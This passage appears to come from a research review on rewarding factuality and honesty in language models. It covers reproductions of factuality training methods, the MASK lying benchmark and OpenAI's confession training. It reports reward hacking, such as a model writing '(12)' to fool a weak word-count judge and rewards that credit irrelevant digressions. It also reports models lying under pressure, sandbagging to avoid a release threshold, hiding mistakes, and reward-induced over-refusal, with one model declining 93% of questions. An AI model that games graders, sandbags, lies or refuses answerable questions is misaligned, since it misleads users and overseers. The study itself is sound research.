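In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) kept the retrieval but had the policy judge its own answers. In their method, RLFH, the policy splits an answer into facts, compares them with Wikipedia passages, and rates how informative each fact is. A program then attaches each fact's reward to the place in the answer where that fact appears. The informativeness rating is meant to stop the policy from refusing to answer or writing very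 little.

RLFH raised the average FActScore of a Llama model from 63.9% to 68.6% and that of a Qwen model from 63.8% to 66.8%, as scored by a larger Qwen model not used in training. The smaller Qwen model still became more cautious, answering 59% of the requests for biographies after training, down from 73%. Using a fixed copy of that model as the judge worked equally well, so its gain did not depend on updating the judge along with the policy.

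A model may repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. Wen and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to validate its own errors, which would then be hard for people to detect. The retrieved passages provide some protection, but only if the policy reads them correctly.

### Five methods, one base model

Researchers have reported these gains with different models, questions, judges and metrics. Amatya and colleagues therefore retrained five methods, first in conditions close to the original ones and then all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. Two others, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from answers that a factuality metric has already scored. The last two, KnowRL and FAITH, use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers, and both can reward the model for declining to answer.

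No method fully reproduced its published results. Starting from the same model, the five methods gave these results on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
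| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

None of the methods produced a general, statistically significant improvement. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO had a small but significant gain in $F_1$ on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain was no longer significant when $K$ was 23 instead of 20.

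FAITH's short answers came mainly from its first training stage, which taught the model to imitate the brief reference answers in question-answering datasets. KnowRL's results show a different problem. Its reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. An attempt with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $3p-1$, so declining has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below two-thirds.

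KnowRL's developers released a trained model whose score on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure excludes questions that a model declines to answer. On their 500 questions, the model went from declining 10% to declining 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### True claims about something else

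FactGRPO's reward is the clearest example of a reward that gives high scores to true but irrelevant claims. In a first training run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. If the relevance term had been active, a better answer could have scored at most 0.1 more for being relevant.

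Amatya and colleagues found at least one supported but irrelevant claim in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The other methods that write long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%. FactGRPO's biographies averaged about 1.1 such claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On more general factual requests, FactGRPO averaged 4.4, slightly more than the untrained model's 4.0. The reward gives credit for digressions, but these figures are weak evidence that training made them more common.

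For all the methods that write long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These drops are probably too large, because the two annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 99% of the claims it kept but on only 55% of those it removed.

### What the reproduction can rule out

In their shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues tested smaller versions of the methods. They trained each method once, using adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters, and left the model's original weights fixed. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and its precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% under its own protocol. The original study had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues had expected only a small gain from such a short run, and they say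 it tests a tenth of the training budget rather than the method.

Some of the original claims held up better. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model on a combined measure of precision and recall. In a 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME, factuality-aware training beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from standard training only 38% of the time, so the published claim that the method preserves helpfulness did not hold. Luo and colleagues improved a Llama model by about six points with the VeriScore reward, which also suggests that fuller training can help.

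Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about discrepancies between their papers and the released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. They provided training data for a final stage that corrects answers using retrieved text, and confirmed that its configuration for the Llama model had been lost. The reproduction had left out this stage, even though most of FAITH's published gain depends on it.

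### Graders in commercial evaluations

AI companies also count incorrect claims when they evaluate their own products. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering GPT-5 and earlier models, shows both error rates and the average number of correct claims per answer. The standard version of GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, down from 12.9% for GPT-4o, but its answers contained 5.9 correct claims instead of 6.8. The version that reasons before answering had an error rate of 4.5% and 7.2 correct claims, compared with 12.7% and 7.7 for its predecessor, o3. Both newer models therefore provided slightly less information, which the error rates alone would not show.

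According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI used a grading model with web access for GPT-5.2. The reasoning version made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. That same GPT-5 model's rate was 4.5% in the earlier chart, so error rates from different tests are not comparable. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, an online collection of public claims.

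Short questions with known answers can be graded without extracting claims and searching for them. On one such test, SimpleQA Verified, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the model's 2026 system card.

These are evaluation results, and a grader used for evaluation need not have supplied any reward.

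## Why support from a source is not honesty

An entailment judge that never made a mistake would detect every swapped name, combine evidence from any number of pages and give no credit for empty phrases. A policy that earned the full reward from this judge would say only what the evidence supports, but it could still be dishonest.

The judge receives only the answer and the evidence, so its score cannot depend on what the model believes, how confident it is or what the reader will conclude.

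### Four answers that a perfect judge accepts

Imagine a model that answers a buyer's questions about a house, and a judge that checks each answer against the surveyor's report. The report fully supports all four of these answers:

| Answer | Problem | Evidence the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The roof dates from 2019 | The surveyor misread an invoice from 2009 | Independent evidence about the roof |
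| The wiring is safe | This is true, but the model believes the wiring is dangerous | The model's belief |
| The cellar was dry in July | The report adds that it floods every winter | The buyer's likely inference |
| The boiler dates from 2018 | The model had not seen the report and guessed | The model's confidence |

If a surveyor's report gives the wrong date for a roof and a model repeats it, the model's answer is faithful to the report. The answer is also honest if the model had no reason to doubt the surveyor. But if the model had also seen an invoice for the roof from 2009, an honest answer would give the surveyor's date and add that the invoice is from 2009. The report does not support that addition, so a faithfulness metric would score the honest answer lower than the false one.

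Some theories of hallucination leave out truth in the same way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a mathematical framework Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so repeating Wikipedia's mistakes does not count as hallucination.

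The answer about the wiring doesn't harm the buyer this time. But the model gave it for some reason other than believing it, perhaps because the buyer seemed to hope for good news. Training reinforces the habit of answering for such reasons along with the answer itself, and that habit can produce falsehoods wherever no judge is checking.

The answer about the cellar misleads by omission. *Truthful AI* counts avoiding this as part of "broad" truthfulness but leaves it out of the narrower standard it proposes, because nobody has a precise test for it. Asking the model afterwards whether a trusted third party would call its statement misleading is a partial remedy. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a similar follow-up, asking models whether they stated anything inaccurate or omitted key facts. Such questions help only if the model answers them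 truthfully. A reward for coverage could also help if its checklist includes the winter flooding.

### Measuring belief separately from assertion

Finding out whether a model believes what it writes requires a second answer to compare with the first. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, obtains one for about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.

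If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers conclude that the tested model has no consistent belief. Otherwise, another language model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If $S$ is the statement under pressure, $B$ is the belief and $T$ is the truth, the tested model lies when $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate when $B \neq T$.

Among ten prominent models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%). The automated labels matched manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. The manual check is better evidence that the labels are accurate, because two automated measures can make the same mistake. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a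 Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's self-reports and a model judge does not show that either matches human judgment.

MASK deliberately leaves out lies of omission, so it would miss the answer about the cellar. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model could score perfectly by evading every question. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more chances to be counted as lying.

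A judge with the right document could catch some of these lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises one of MASK's six types of test, in which the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something false. The judge could use those facts as the premise. When the facts come only from the model's training, the neutral answers are the only evidence of what it believes.

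### The case for judging truth instead

If a model were rewarded whenever $S = B$, it could earn the reward by changing its belief to match its statement. *Truthful AI* calls this "strategic delusion" and gives it as one reason not to rely on honesty alone. Suppose a sales assistant earns 1 for telling buyers that the wiring is safe and 1 for stating what it believes. If it believes the wiring is dangerous, it earns 1 whether it lies or tells the truth. If training leads it to believe the wiring is safe, it earns 2 by saying so.

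Beliefs may also be impossible to identify. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes. A system made of many parts could resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. Checking whether a statement is true avoids both problems.

*Truthful AI* therefore proposes a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. A model that repeated the surveyor's mistake in good faith would probably not break this rule.

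*Truthful AI* acknowledges a practical difficulty with the proposal, which is that no one knows everything that is true, and whoever decides what is true could abuse the role for propaganda or censorship. In training, a judge of truth still judges entailment, using search results as its evidence. A perfectly truthful system would almost certainly be honest, but the MASK results show that a system that is right about most things can still lie.

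A reasonable compromise is to reward truth and measure belief only in evaluation. If the neutral questions are left out of the reward, the policy can't increase its reward by changing its answers to them.

### When a guess pays

A judge doesn't have to observe confidence in order to make it matter. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p - (1-p)c$, which is positive when

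$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, every guess is worth making. If they carry a penalty of $c$, a guess is worth making only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, which is 50% when $c$ is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. A model that is 30% sure of the boiler's date gains 0.3 on average by guessing when there is no penalty, and loses 0.4 on average when the penalty is 1. A lucky guess still earns the full reward, but with that penalty, guessing at 30% confidence loses reward over many questions.

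In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks set $c$ to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. With $c$ at zero, abstaining is never the best choice. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

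Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but not if the grading favours guesses. Access to search does not remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

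They propose stating the threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for $c$. Evaluators could then test a model at several thresholds to see whether it abstains when it should. They show what the grading rewards, but they ran no training experiment to measure how much of the problem the grading causes. They also concede that classifying answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, such as "sometime in autumn".

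The same arithmetic gives the threshold that each common entailment reward sets for adding one more claim to an answer:

| Reward | A claim is worth adding if its chance of acceptance is above |
|---|---|
| Number of supported claims | 0% |
| +1 if supported, $-c$ if not | $c/(1+c)$ |
| Share of claims supported | The expected share for the rest of the answer |
| 1 only if every claim is supported | No value, since any doubt lowers the reward |

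Under the third rule, a model should omit a claim that is 80% likely to pass if the rest of the answer averages 90%, but include it if the rest averages 70%. The threshold depends on the other claims in the answer, not on how much certainty the reader needs.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold was 50%. For comparison, they trained a second version with a binary reward that gave −1 both for declining and for a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents, in percent:

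| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. The three-level reward more than halved the wrong answers. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-level reward declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong.

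The gain in correct answers depended on retrieval. Without retrieved documents to supply new information, the method mainly replaced wrong answers with refusals. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers went from 32.1% to 31.0%. A Qwen model's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining. If declining earns $a$, a guess pays when $p > (1+a)/2$. The model's behaviour on CRAG followed this threshold closely:

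| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for a refusal, because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers (37.2 points). But that measure also counts refusals as 0. If a refusal were worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 points and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right value depends on the application, and a threshold can also fail badly, as when KnowRL's reward for refusing led its model to refuse almost everything.

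This reward moves a model toward answering only the questions it can get right, which is a large part of honesty about uncertainty. But it requires known answers, and it doesn't compare refusals with the model's confidence. The model could therefore learn to decline questions that look difficult, including some it could have answered.

### Keeping only the reliable steps

When a question calls for a long answer, a model that declines to respond also withholds what it does know. When Luo and colleagues tested a method that trains models to abstain, Llama-3.1-8B's average VeriScore $F_1$ on five sets of questions fell from 61.5 to 24.2. Their own method, calibration-aware generation, has the model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then write an answer from the reliable steps.

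For each training example, a model first reasoned and answered as usual. VeriScore then checked the claims in each reasoning step against search results, and a step was labelled reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 rewrote the answer so that it relied only on those steps and contained nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, without reinforcement learning.

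This method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average $F_1$ to 71.8, about four points higher than reinforcement learning on VeriScore itself did. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a larger model as its teacher. The gains persisted when the models could read retrieved documents. Llama's average on the two sets tested that way rose from 75.2 to 84.8.

Switching labels from reliable to unreliable made answers shorter, and the opposite switch made them longer. After training, the Qwen models' final answers were around 60% shorter. Because $F_1$ includes an estimate of recall, most of the lost text was probably not supported fact.

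The labels train the model to predict whether a search will find support for a step, and do not directly record what the model believes. It may therefore mark an obscure truth as unreliable even if it would give the same answer every time. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main evaluation, so any faults in its method affect both.

### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward aimed more directly at honesty. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats keeps the answer's reward and gets more for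 admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, not 4.4% of violations. If it had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed.

The judge of the confession cannot observe beliefs either. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it doesn't need to, because admitting a fault is usually easier than defending a lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of success, while a trick has a 50% chance of passing the tests, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked.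 If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, which made the judge worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. A miscounted sentence is easy to check once the model points it out, but subtler faults may not be.

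One objection is that a model might confess just as well when asked, without special training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated plainly that it had failed an instruction, while the untrained one more often expressed uncertainty. Results varied between tests, and confessions seemed to get worse after training on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In most of the apparent failures to confess on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a threshold that would block its release.

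Other limits are harder to remove. In most failed confessions, the model had not detected its mistake, so honesty could not have revealed it. A confession also covers only what developers think to ask about. In tests by Barak and colleagues, a monitoring model often did worse when given the confession instead of the written reasoning, though many of those tests concerned hidden influences on an answer rather than misconduct. Finally, a confession does not correct the answer that the user has already received.

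A later paper, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), gives a further reason for caution about self-reports. Models read descriptions of situations and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and they understated harmful behaviour. Confessions are an easier case because the model can reread what it has just done. The underlying problem was still present in September 2026, when Constantin reported in *Not solved* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

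### Where support is still worth rewarding

Honesty matters most to readers who have to take the model's word. But a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract can read the contract, and a nurse who asks about a patient's medication can open the record. They want to know what the document contains, and a grounded answer with a precise citation lets them check. *Truthful AI* lists retrieving facts from trusted sources as one way to make AI systems more truthful.

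In these settings, most of the problems with the house are less serious. If the source is reliable, a faithful report of it is usually true. As long as the clause is there, a statement is equally useful to the lawyer whether or not the model believes it. The lawyer can also catch a wrong guess by following the citation. An entailment reward also takes less work than MASK, which requires several neutral questions to establish a single belief.

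A summary can mislead by leaving facts out even when its source supports every claim. If a summary tells a lawyer that either party can leave a contract with 30 days' notice, the cited clause will confirm it, but the lawyer may never reach the later clause that suspends this right for the first year. A reward for support must therefore be paired with a separate reward for including the facts that would change the reader's decision, and someone who knows what the reader is deciding has to choose those facts.
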